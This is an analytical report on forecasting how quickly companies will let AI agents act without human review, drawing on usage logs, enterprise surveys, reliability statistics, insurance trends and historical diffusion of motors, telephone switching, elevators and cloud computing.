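Savings may first appear as slower hiring. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied GitHub Copilot adoption at 5,414 large firms. Some firms had contract reviews with GitHub scheduled soon after Copilot launched, which made early adoption easier for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Among firms that adopted because of this timing, technical hiring was 29 percent lower a year later, falling from about 55 to 39 people a quarter. Departures did not rise, and total technical headcount did not detectably change. Sixteen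 fewer hires a quarter is 0.2 percent of an average workforce of 8,000, so the effect on the wage bill would take years to build up. The data end in June 2025, before most companies had coding agents.

Competition can prevent productivity gains from raising profits at all. If every firm in a market cuts its costs by 2 percent and lowers its prices to match, customers benefit and profits stay about the same. Each firm still has to adopt the tool, because one that doesn't would have higher costs than its rivals.

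The lag between wide use of agents and a visible effect on profit is hard to estimate. The company in He and colleagues' study took ten months to double its output under unusually good conditions, with no limits on tool spending and many new projects. He and colleagues compare this with the computers firms bought between the 1970s and 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised work and trained people. A reasonable guess for the lag is one to three years at software companies, and longer where systems are old or results are hard to check. Most companies that were scaling agents in 2026 had not had that long, so flat profits that year are only weak evidence against agents. If companies that had used agents widely since 2026 still reported no effect in 2029, that would be a much stronger reason to lower a forecast.

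## Judging how fast companies let agents act without review

To forecast how fast companies will let agents work without review, a forecaster needs evidence of reliance, which means letting an agent's actions take effect before anyone has looked at them. Higher productivity and wider use are not enough, because a company can use an agent and gain from it while a person still checks everything it does. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 technology professionals by the programmers' site Stack Overflow. Agent use at work had risen sharply in a year, but most organisations still limited what agents could do by themselves.

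### Signs of reliance

The signs to look for are the share of actions approved automatically, how long agents run unsupervised, the share of results that people check, and the kinds of action agents may take.

Approval settings are the easiest to count. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes three settings for each kind of action: always allow, ask first, or block. A user might let an agent read her calendar freely but make it ask before sending an invitation. "Always allow" clearly signals reliance, but "ask first" does not prove that anyone checks. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports a 93 percent approval rate for permission requests. Either most requests were fine or people clicked without reading, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated requests. A company could test whether its staff check requests by planting known errors among them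 and counting how many the staff reject.

Run length is harder to interpret, because a long run can involve little work and little trust in the agent. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of companies' Claude Code logs by a firm that tracks software teams' work, found that the median session lasted one minute and that one in 1,000 lasted more than 94 minutes. But one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish, and others resumed every ten minutes to check for something that had not happened.

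The share of results that people check is the most direct sign of how much companies let agents act without review, but few companies publish it. At the software company that set out to double its output, people came to review a smaller share of code changes. This may have happened more because reviewers were overloaded than because evidence showed the code needed less checking.

Finally, an agent with read-only access can run all night without anyone relying on it to change anything. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm, 90 percent of retailers and 85 percent of construction firms in its research limited agents to read-only access.

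### What Anthropic's usage logs show

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy covers the first two signs in detail. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. People who work this way still oversee the agent, but they don't review each action before it takes effect.

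Part of the rise may occur because the users who stay were more willing to approve everything automatically from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Suppose 40 of 100 new users are enthusiasts who approve everything automatically in 45 percent of sessions, and the other 60 do so in 3 percent. The average is about 20 percent. If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the figure for experienced users is 45 percent, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some people may have taken a while to find the automatic approval setting.

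The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That threshold then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, so the growth came from a small minority of uses.

Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) by agents its customers had built. People appeared to be involved in 73 percent of the calls, and only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. These figures are reassuring for single actions but less so for whole tasks. If each call independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, about a third of 50-step tasks would include at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992^50). People were also less involved in complex tasks (67 percent of tool calls) than in the simplest ones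 (87 percent), partly because approving hundreds of steps is impractical.

Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". One reason is that run lengths grew smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users were catching up with what models could already do. The other is that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the second finding would also fit a simpler explanation, that the models improved and needed less help.

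The overhang seems largest when we compare these runs with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly, because METR's figure measures how long a person would take and the run lengths measure how long the agent works. An agent that does a five-hour job in 20 minutes has used all the ability METR measured, even though its run lasted only 20 minutes.

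A 50 percent success rate is also far too low for unreviewed work. By Ord's half-life calculation, a model that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about four minutes. Whether companies are holding back a capable agent therefore depends on how reliable it has to be. It is plausible that they are doing so in software, where people can test and undo most work, but Anthropic's data do not establish this for payments or contracts.

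### VentureBeat's surveys

The technology news site VentureBeat asks companies whether they let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share of firms with autonomous agents that already did so or were building towards it within a year fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

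A fall of 19 points in a month is large, but the two surveys may not be comparable, because they drew on separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to answer. The August survey had 140 respondents, or about 118 without the 16 percent who had no autonomous agents. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a summary of the July results, reports 108 respondents. If 16 percent of them also had no agents, the 95% interval for the fall is about 6 to 32 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall this large if the samples were random.

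The August group included more people with the final say on buying AI (53 percent, up from 44), but this doesn't explain the fall. These people were keener than the average respondent in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure slightly. Among these buyers alone, the share fell from 88 to 61 percent.

Another result in the same surveys casts more doubt on the comparison. The share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31 percent in July to 59 percent in August. Companies are unlikely to have adopted one vendor's tools that quickly. The August survey more likely reached different kinds of company, which may also explain some of the apparent loss of trust.

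VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that in June, 66 percent allowed such changes or were building towards them. That figure appears to cover all respondents, including those without agents, so it can't be compared directly with the 75 and 56 percent. The table makes the three surveys comparable. The figures marked "about" assume that 16 percent of respondents had no agents in each month.

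| Survey in 2026 | Respondents | Allow or building, all respondents | Allow or building, firms with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | 66% | about 79% |
| July | 108 | about 63% | 75% |
| August | 140 | 47% | 56% |

Most of the fall since June was in the share of all respondents whose companies were building towards allowing unreviewed changes. That share went from 33 to 20 percent, a little more than sampling error would explain. The share already allowing them went from 34 to 27 percent, which is within sampling error. The safest reading is that in mid-2026, between a quarter and a third of the companies in this technology-minded audience let agents make some low-risk changes without review, and that fewer of the rest were preparing to do so than in June. VentureBeat's figures do not show that companies took autonomy away from agents that already had it.

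Survey estimates of how many companies let agents act without review vary widely with the wording of the question. RCPmag (2026) reports a survey by Caylent, a cloud services company, in which 98 percent of enterprise leaders would let agents change live systems by themselves "under specific conditions". Since respondents could imagine any conditions, this shows only that 2 percent would always refuse. Fortune (2025) reports a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders, sponsored by Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato, in which only 6 percent of companies fully trusted agents and another 43 percent trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Pogorelec (2026) describes a survey in which over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. But an AI system that can act on its own may not be allowed to do so on anything important.

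Leaders' expectations need even more caution. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61 percent of leaders expected most agents to be "generally autonomous" within four years, with humans overseeing them. That description could cover both a company where clerks approve every payment and one where a manager reads a monthly report.

### How many clean cases trust requires

A company that wants evidence before it drops review can run the agent, check every result and count the failures. Suppose the agent fails on a share *p* of cases, independently of one another. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

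(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a company therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. Chatrath and colleagues' qualification test works the same way, because a system passes only if the low end of its estimated reliability range reaches the target.

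How long this takes depends on how often the task comes up. Calder's agent prepares 6,000 invoices a month. Suppose Calder also wants an agent to handle its 100 supplier contracts a month.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 6,000 invoices a month | Time at 100 contracts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days | 3 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Half a month | 30 months |
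| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 months | 25 years |

Calder could therefore justify letting an agent handle invoices without review within weeks, while an equally good contract agent would need two and a half years to show the same reliability. Mistakes in contracts are also likely to cost more, so Calder would probably want a stricter target for them. This is a reason to expect unreviewed use to spread first in frequent, low-value work, even if agents are just as accurate at other tasks.

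The table is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the checker notices every failure. If she catches only 80 percent of them, Calder needs 3,750 apparently clean cases instead of 3,000. The table also assumes that no failure occurs, but an agent only slightly better than the target will usually fail at least once. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. To have an 80 percent chance, it must fail no more than about once in 13,000. The trial can continue after one failure, but the number of cases required rises to about 4,700.

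A company also collects evidence more slowly once it relaxes review. If Calder checks a random 5 percent of invoices, it sees 300 results a month and needs ten months to collect another 3,000.

A model update may restart the count of clean cases, because those cases came from the old model and the new one may fail on different cases even if it fails less often overall. Users also seem to reassess new models. In Jellyfish's logs, the longest Claude Opus 4.6 runs lasted a fairly steady 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, the longest runs rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90.

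New versions of Opus came out roughly every two months in 2026. If Calder installed each one and restarted its count, its contract agent would never have more than about 200 clean cases, which can only rule out failure rates above 1.5 percent. Calder could instead keep the old model, as one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed did, or test the new model on stored contracts whose correct handling Calder already knows. Stored cases can replace most of the count for work such as data entry. They are less useful where the agent negotiates with a supplier, because nobody knows how the supplier would have replied to a different message.

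Many companies will not wait for 3,000 cases and may instead rely on a vendor's assurances, another company's experience or a manager's impression. The 3/*n* rule gives how long a careful company needs to wait, so it is most useful for forecasts about banks, hospitals and other organisations that must justify their decisions to an auditor.

### What slows or reverses trust

Even if Calder's invoice agent meets its target of one failure in 1,000, it will make about six mistakes a month, and a month without one would be rare. Whether Calder keeps relying on the agent depends less on its average accuracy than on how much the worst mistake costs and who pays for it.

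Large companies can reverse a decision to automate, as Ford did. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Ford handed vehicle quality checks to automated systems and let go of veteran engineers who had done them. In June 2026 it put 350 experienced engineers back on quality, some of them former employees. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly thought that AI and its existing design requirements would be enough to produce a good product. Ford's systems were not agents in the sense used here, so the case is evidence about how companies react to disappointing automation, not about how often agents disappoint.

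A failure does not always make a company more cautious. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61 percent of respondents whose companies test agents before release said that an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. Yet Renascence reports that in July, companies with such a failure were moving faster than others to remove human review. The most likely explanation is that companies that use agents heavily have more failures and are also more enthusiastic about agents. Most of these failures may also have done little harm. Forecasters should therefore not expect every publicised mistake to slow adoption, and should give more weight to incidents after which a company restores review.

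Liability matters because the risk of a rare large loss can outweigh an average gain. Suppose letting an agent handle contracts without review would save Calder €100,000 a year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of a €3 million loss. The expected loss is €30,000 a year, so Calder would gain €70,000 a year on average. If losing €3 million would bankrupt the company, it may still refuse to drop the review. An insurer that took on the risk for €45,000 a year would leave Calder €55,000 better off and make the agent acceptable. If no insurer will cover the risk, Calder has good reason to keep a person checking.

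Insurers have not decided whether to cover such risks. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most cyber policies are written for security events, such as break-ins. An agent can cause a loss without an attacker or a break-in, by using access that the company deliberately gave it. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base prices. Most are clarifying how existing policies apply rather than excluding AI, and some sell separate cover for AI errors. But some executives said that parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for two kinds of loss. One is a failure of a single model that affects many companies at once. The other is a costly decision by an agent that was working as designed, which is the risk a company takes on when it removes review.

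General liability insurance, which covers injury and damage to others, seems to be tightening faster. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that more insurers are asking US state regulators for permission to use three standard exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and most clients had not checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Companies that don't know about an exclusion won't slow down because of it, so the effect on adoption may come only after the first large rejected claims. Many other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes, according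 to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

Regulation can prevent companies from letting agents act without review, however accurate the agents are. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Companies' own compliance staff can also prevent unreviewed use. A viewpoint article from INFORMS (2025), a professional association for operations research, argues that compliance and risk teams block agents whose behaviour they cannot audit. The article promotes shared testing platforms as the remedy and does not measure how often this happens. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily adding safety.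 It has a commercial interest because it sells agents, but its usage data do suggest that experienced users find such approval impractical.

A company can also suddenly lose access to a reliable agent, as users of Claude Fable 5 did for 19 days in June 2026. If it has dismissed the clerks who used to do the work, it cannot easily return to doing the work by hand. This risk is a reason to keep some clerks and have a second vendor ready. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that the median enterprise in another VentureBeat survey ran three platforms for coordinating agents, partly to avoid depending on one vendor. Spare platforms and spare staff reduce the saving from automation. A substitute model also needs its own record of clean cases before it can work unreviewed.

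A forecaster can include these brakes by estimating how many companies restore review as well as how many drop it. Suppose 20 percent of companies let agents do a task unreviewed. Each year, 10 percent of the companies that still review the task stop, and 5 percent of those that had stopped start again. The unreviewed share rises to 27 percent after a year (20 + 8 − 1) and eventually levels off at 67 percent (10 ÷ 15), when as many companies restore review as drop it. If incidents and insurance problems double the rate of reversal to 10 percent, the share is still 26 percent after a year, but it levels off at 50 percent. Reversals are therefore easy to overlook in early adoption figures, even when they will greatly limit the spread of unreviewed use.

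## Using past automation as a guide to speed

Nobody has yet measured how quickly companies drop or restore review of agents, so a forecaster can take a starting estimate from past automation instead. Economic historians have adoption dates and shares for several machines that worked long before most companies used them, and they know something about why the companies waited.

### The diffusion curve

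A diffusion curve plots the share of possible adopters that have adopted a technology over time. It is often S-shaped, because adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again as fewer non-adopters remain. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic:

share in year *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

*K* is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off. The midpoint, *m*, is the year adoption reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate, *r*, sets how steep the curve is. While adopters are still rare, their number multiplies by about e^*r* each year, so an *r* of 0.5 means early growth of about 65 percent a year.

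Suppose 80 percent of companies will eventually use invoice agents, the midpoint is 2032 and the growth rate *r* is 0.5. The formula gives about 10 percent in 2028, 40 percent in 2032 and about 70 percent in 2036. Adoption takes 4.4/*r* years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of the 80 percent ceiling, or about nine years here.

A forecaster who assumes a ceiling can estimate the growth rate from two observed shares, *s*₁ and *s*₂:

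*r* = [ln(*s*₂/(*K* − *s*₂)) − ln(*s*₁/(*K* − *s*₁))] / years between them

### What the founding studies found

*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed among American farmers, area by area. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) attributes the differences between the curves mainly to profit. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, but a 15 percent gain is nine extra bushels an acre on land that yields 60 and only three on land that yields 20. Farmers on the better land switched faster. Larger gains were also easier to notice, so those farmers needed less time to convince themselves.

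Profit also affected how far adoption eventually went. By 1959 nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas the share had levelled off at 30 to 60 percent. Yields there were so low and variable that hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

Some areas that looked slow to adopt hybrid corn had no suitable hybrid to plant. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, more than ten years after those for the Corn Belt. Agents may spread in a similar way. An agent that works well at a software company is weak evidence that one exists for an insurer's claims system, and until one does, the insurer's lack of adoption isn't a sign of resistance.

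Farmers ran something like pilots, too. Almost none planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it.

Companies' adoption of machinery followed similar rules. According to *A Model of the Imitation Process* (Mansfield, 1962), a firm is more likely to adopt a technique if the technique is more profitable and more firms already use it, and less likely if it requires a larger investment. Mansfield had earlier tested such a model on twelve innovations, including diesel locomotives and continuous mining machines, in four industries and found that it fitted well. The time for half of the firms to adopt an innovation ranged from about one year to 15 and averaged just under eight.

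Imitation alone can produce an S-shaped adoption curve. Suppose a firm's yearly chance of adopting is half the share of firms that have already adopted. When 10 percent have adopted, 5 percent of the remaining 90 percent follow, which adds 4.5 points. At 50 percent, a quarter of the remaining firms follow, which adds 12.5 points. At 90 percent, the gain falls back to 4.5 points because few firms are left. The peer effects among Microsoft's engineers suggest that something similar happens inside companies.

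### Electric motors and the factories built for steam

A factory first used an electric motor to drive machinery in about 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) estimates that motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and 78 percent in 1929. The share passed 50 percent in about 1919, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

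In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to rows of machines. Many early adopters replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. Even the later systems, in which each motor drove a smaller group of machines, typically cut coal use by only 20 to 25 percent. Fuel was about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 percent of those costs.

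The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which let them remove the shafts and arrange machines in the order of the work. Devine quotes an engineer's report from 1901 that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. But the full benefit usually required a new building, and David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old plants that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Cheaper electricity after about 1914 and heavy investment in the 1920s ended the delay.

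Giving an agent one step of an office process and leaving the rest unchanged is much like replacing the steam engine and keeping the shafts. Calder's invoice agent saves some of a clerk's time, but a process designed around agents might check prices when Calder places an order and so prevent most invoice disputes. A company that has just installed a new accounting system has good reason to put off such a redesign.

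### Telephone switching and the tasks around it

Telephone companies once employed operators to connect each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could do this work in 1889, but AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that dial service covered 32 percent of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940.

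Mechanical telephone switching was not ready to replace operators in 1889. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s found no worthwhile savings and no better service than operators gave, and the machines did not match operators on speed and errors until the late 1910s. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Bell managers also valued operators' flexibility and disliked making customers do the dialling.

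Switching was also tied to almost everything else the company did. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped people who had the wrong number. Callers asked for an exchange by name, which they could not dial until AT&T added letters to the numeric dial. Each conversion also required new telephones and directories, lessons for customers and sometimes a new building.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such ties can block automation. Suppose each department's work costs 1.00 per unit before savings. Automating the central task saves 0.15, automating the department's own task saves another 0.15, and using the same method for both, whether manual or automated, saves 0.20. The cost is 0.80 when both tasks are manual. Automating only the central task raises it to 0.85, because the company gains 0.15 but loses the 0.20 saving from matching methods. Automating both lowers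 it to 0.50. A company in this position may reject one automation project after another and then change everything at once.

Even after AT&T had solved these problems, mechanical switching was worth the cost mainly in large markets. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers can form about a billion pairs. Small towns had far fewer possible connections to handle, so AT&T had less reason to convert them.

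New telephone companies were quicker to adopt automatic switching. After Bell's original patents expired in 1894, some 6,000 independent companies started within three years, according to the Richmond Fed, and they held about half the market by 1907. They had no established manual system to protect, and they concentrated on small towns and rural areas, where automatic switching spread first, partly because round-the-clock operators were hard to provide. But AT&T bought many of them, and by 1932 it served nearly 80 percent of American telephones.

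### Elevators that worked without an operator

The automatic elevator is the closest of these cases to an agent working without review, because passengers had to trust the machine with their safety. In the popular account, the public refused to trust it. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015) dates the automatic elevator to about 1900 and describes passengers who stepped in, saw no operator and walked out. The public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with it.

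Fear explains only part of that delay, because the automatic elevator of 1900 could not do the operator's job in a busy building. According to Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, it answered one call at a time, stopped accurately only at low speed and relied on passengers to open and close the doors. In the 1920s the manufacturer Otis solved the first two problems, but passengers still had to work the doors. Some busy buildings used operators at rush hour and let the elevator run automatically at quiet times, much as a company might let an AI agent handle only the easy cases on its own. The elevator engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950.

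The delay due to trust came after that. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* cites a 1954 report that most elevators going into large new buildings in New York were automatic, but that operators would run them until the owners believed tenants were ready to press the buttons. Manufacturers added recorded voices, a stop button and a telephone to reassure passengers. Owners also had a reason to hurry, because a 1945 strike by New York's operators had kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs.

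Once the owners were convinced, elevator operators disappeared fairly quickly. Their number in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, or about 9 percent a year, according to Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The Empire State Building's management planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators and expected to recover the cost within five years by dismissing 65 operators.

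Most of the change took less than 15 years, counting from 1950, when the machine could do the whole job. A forecaster who counts from 1900 would conclude instead that people took half a century to trust it. Similarly, companies that keep clerks to approve an agent's work may be nervous about a finished product or sensibly cautious about an unfinished one. A forecaster can tell which only from the agent's record on those companies' own cases.

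### Cloud computing

Cloud computing, in which a company rents computers and software over the internet, is a more recent comparison. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 19 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees paid for cloud services in 2014 and about 45 percent did in 2023. The countries covered changed slightly when Britain left the EU.

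Cloud services needed little money up front, so on Mansfield's account they should have spread quickly. Doubt and lack of knowledge were the main obstacles. In Eurostat's 2014 survey, 39 percent of the businesses that used the cloud said the risk of a security breach limited their use, and 42 percent of those that didn't use it said they knew too little about it. Many businesses also owned servers that still worked, as factories had once owned working steam engines. The 45 percent includes businesses that rented only email.

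### How fast generative AI has spread

Individuals have taken up generative AI much faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. In a survey published by the St. Louis Fed, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. They put use of the personal computer at about 20 percent three years after IBM launched its first model, and use of the internet at about 30 percent three years after it opened to commercial traffic.

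The comparison somewhat favors generative AI. A personal computer cost well over a thousand dollars in the early 1980s, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. Many people also use generative AI lightly. In the same survey, workers spent about 6 percent of their working hours using it.

The table compares growth rates from the historical cases with rates from the surveys of AI use. Each rate is calculated from two observations, with an assumed ceiling of 100 percent. The table leaves out elevators because there is no series of shares over time for them.

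| What spread | Shares | Growth rate (*r*) | Years from 10 to 90% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of drive capacity | 25% in 1909, 78% in 1929 | 0.12 | 37 |
| Dial telephones, share of AT&T's system | 32% in 1930, 60% in 1940 | 0.12 | 38 |
| Cloud services, share of EU businesses | 19% in 2014, 45% in 2023 | 0.14 | 32 |
| Daily AI use, share of US employees (Gallup) | 10% in 2025, 16% in 2026 | 0.54 | 8 |
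| Scaling agents, share of large organisations (McKinsey) | 27% in 2025, 40% in 2026 | 0.59 | 7 |
| Scaling agents, share of smaller organisations (McKinsey) | 21% in 2025, 22% in 2026 | 0.06 | 74 |

Large organisations appear to be scaling agents several times as fast as factories installed motors, although it takes little to count as scaling. One year of survey data is also a weak basis for a growth rate. If McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 samples were the same size, sampling error alone means the rate for large organisations could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.85. The rate for smaller organisations can't be distinguished from zero.

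Individuals can start using AI faster than companies can reorganise around it, because individual use requires few changes. A Calder clerk who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a supplier needs no budget or new software, reads the draft before sending it and can stop whenever she likes. Before an agent can pay the supplier, the company must give it access to the bank account, limit what it may spend, keep a record that satisfies the auditor and make somebody responsible for its mistakes. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a similar distinction between "point solutions", which fit into existing work, and "system solutions", which require a redesign. They say hybrid seed spread quickly wherever it suited local conditions partly because it fitted into existing farming.

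The near-universal use of agents inside OpenAI shows that an employer can remove many of these obstacles if it wants to, but few employers are as well placed as OpenAI to do so.

### Where the method goes wrong

Historians draw diffusion curves for technologies that spread, so a forecast based on those curves assumes that AI agents will spread too. Some technologies don't, such as the video telephone AT&T sold in the 1970s, which attracted too few customers to fit a curve to. A forecaster can account for this by including the chance of failure. If the forecaster thinks there is a 70 percent chance that agents will become reliable enough for unreviewed work, and past cases suggest that 20 percent of companies would then use them that way by some date, the expected share is 14 percent, plus any contribution from the case where agents don't become reliable enough.

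Complete automation is even rarer. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated in the last 60* (2017) reports the economist James Bessen's finding that, of 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation had since eliminated only the elevator operator. Elevators are therefore an unrepresentative model for agents.

The ceiling is also unknown early on. Suppose 5 percent of companies let agents do a certain kind of work without review, and two years later 10 percent do. The table shows the curve continuing from there.

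| Assumed ceiling | Three years later | Six years later |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 51% |
| 30% | 20% | 27% |

The two curves differ by only 5 points after three years but by 24 after six, so an error in the ceiling matters much more for long-range forecasts than for short-range ones. Griliches noted that better hybrids would raise the ceiling, and better models could do the same for agents.

Early growth can mislead even a forecaster who assumes the right ceiling. Someone in 1909 who knew that motors had gone from 5 to 25 percent in ten years, and who assumed a ceiling of 100 percent, would have predicted 68 percent for 1919 and 93 percent for 1929. The actual figures were just over 50 and 78 percent, because the factories that were easiest to convert had converted first. The rise from 27 to 40 percent in McKinsey's figures could mislead forecasters in the same way.

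The choice of start date can change the answer even more. Interpolating between AT&T's figures for 1930 and 1940 puts the halfway point in about 1936, which is 47 years after Strowger's invention but 17 after AT&T's first dial telephones. For agents, a forecaster could start counting in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, or in late 2025, when many programmers say coding agents began to work. Counting 17 years from each gives 2039 and 2042, and counting 47 gives 2069 and 2072.

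Griliches avoided the problem by dating the start in each area to the year when hybrid corn reached 10 percent of the acreage. The order of these dates closely matched the order in which good hybrids had become available (a rank correlation of 0.93). By that standard, adoption of checked agents at large companies has clearly started. Adoption of broad-scope autonomous agents may not have, since no survey shows close to 10 percent of companies using them.

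Finally, the logistic curve treats time as the cause of adoption, as Griliches remarked looking back on his early work. The formula has no term for a better AI model, a large insurance loss or a change in the law. A historical growth rate is a reasonable starting point, but the forecaster has to adjust it separately for such events.

### Whether agents are a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the historical pattern to hold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve within months, but people and organisations take years or decades to change their rules and working habits. Safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, because developers have to learn from real use and can only extend it gradually.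 They expect AI to have large effects, as electricity did, and more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

Other writers think agents will escape this pattern because they resemble workers more than machines. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could take on like a new employee and reach through the same messaging and software as everyone else. He expects many companies to pass over weaker systems because they need too much adaptation, and he predicts that adoption will jump once an agent needs hardly any. In December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument, calling slow diffusion an excuse for missing abilities. A model that matched a skilled employee, he said, would be easier to bring in than a person, because it could read a company's files in minutes and an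 employer that found one good model could hire as many copies as it needed.

In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, automatic switching was costly to introduce because the tasks around it assumed a human operator. If an agent can read the same emails, use the same screens and answer the same questions as a clerk, companies would avoid much of this mismatch and could automate one task at a time. This difference from motors and telephone switches is the strongest reason to expect a growth rate above 0.12.

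But employers don't trust new employees immediately either. Calder would not let a clerk approve €100,000 payments in her first week, however good her references were. And a clerk is easier to trust than an agent, because Calder would know who was responsible if she stole the money, and a thousand copies of her would not repeat her mistakes at other companies. A remote-worker agent removes the cost of adapting the software, but it still has to build a record of clean cases.

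A second argument for fast adoption is that agents can help to install themselves by writing the code that links them to old systems, preparing the data and drafting the tests. Suppose Calder takes 18 months to bring an agent into production, with eight months spent on technical work and ten on contracts, security approval, training and a trial period. If agents do the technical work four times as fast, the total falls to 12 months, but doubling their speed again would save only one more month.

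New firms are the third route. A firm that starts with agents has no old process to protect and no staff to retrain, so slow companies might lose their customers before they finish reorganising. The independent telephone companies are evidence that newcomers can adopt first and take a large share of a market, but also that an established firm can buy its challengers and then take decades to convert. Growth from a small base also takes time. If agent-based firms have 1 percent of a market and double their share every year, they reach 8 percent after three years and 64 percent after six. New banks and insurers also need licences and capital, which agents don't make much easier to get.

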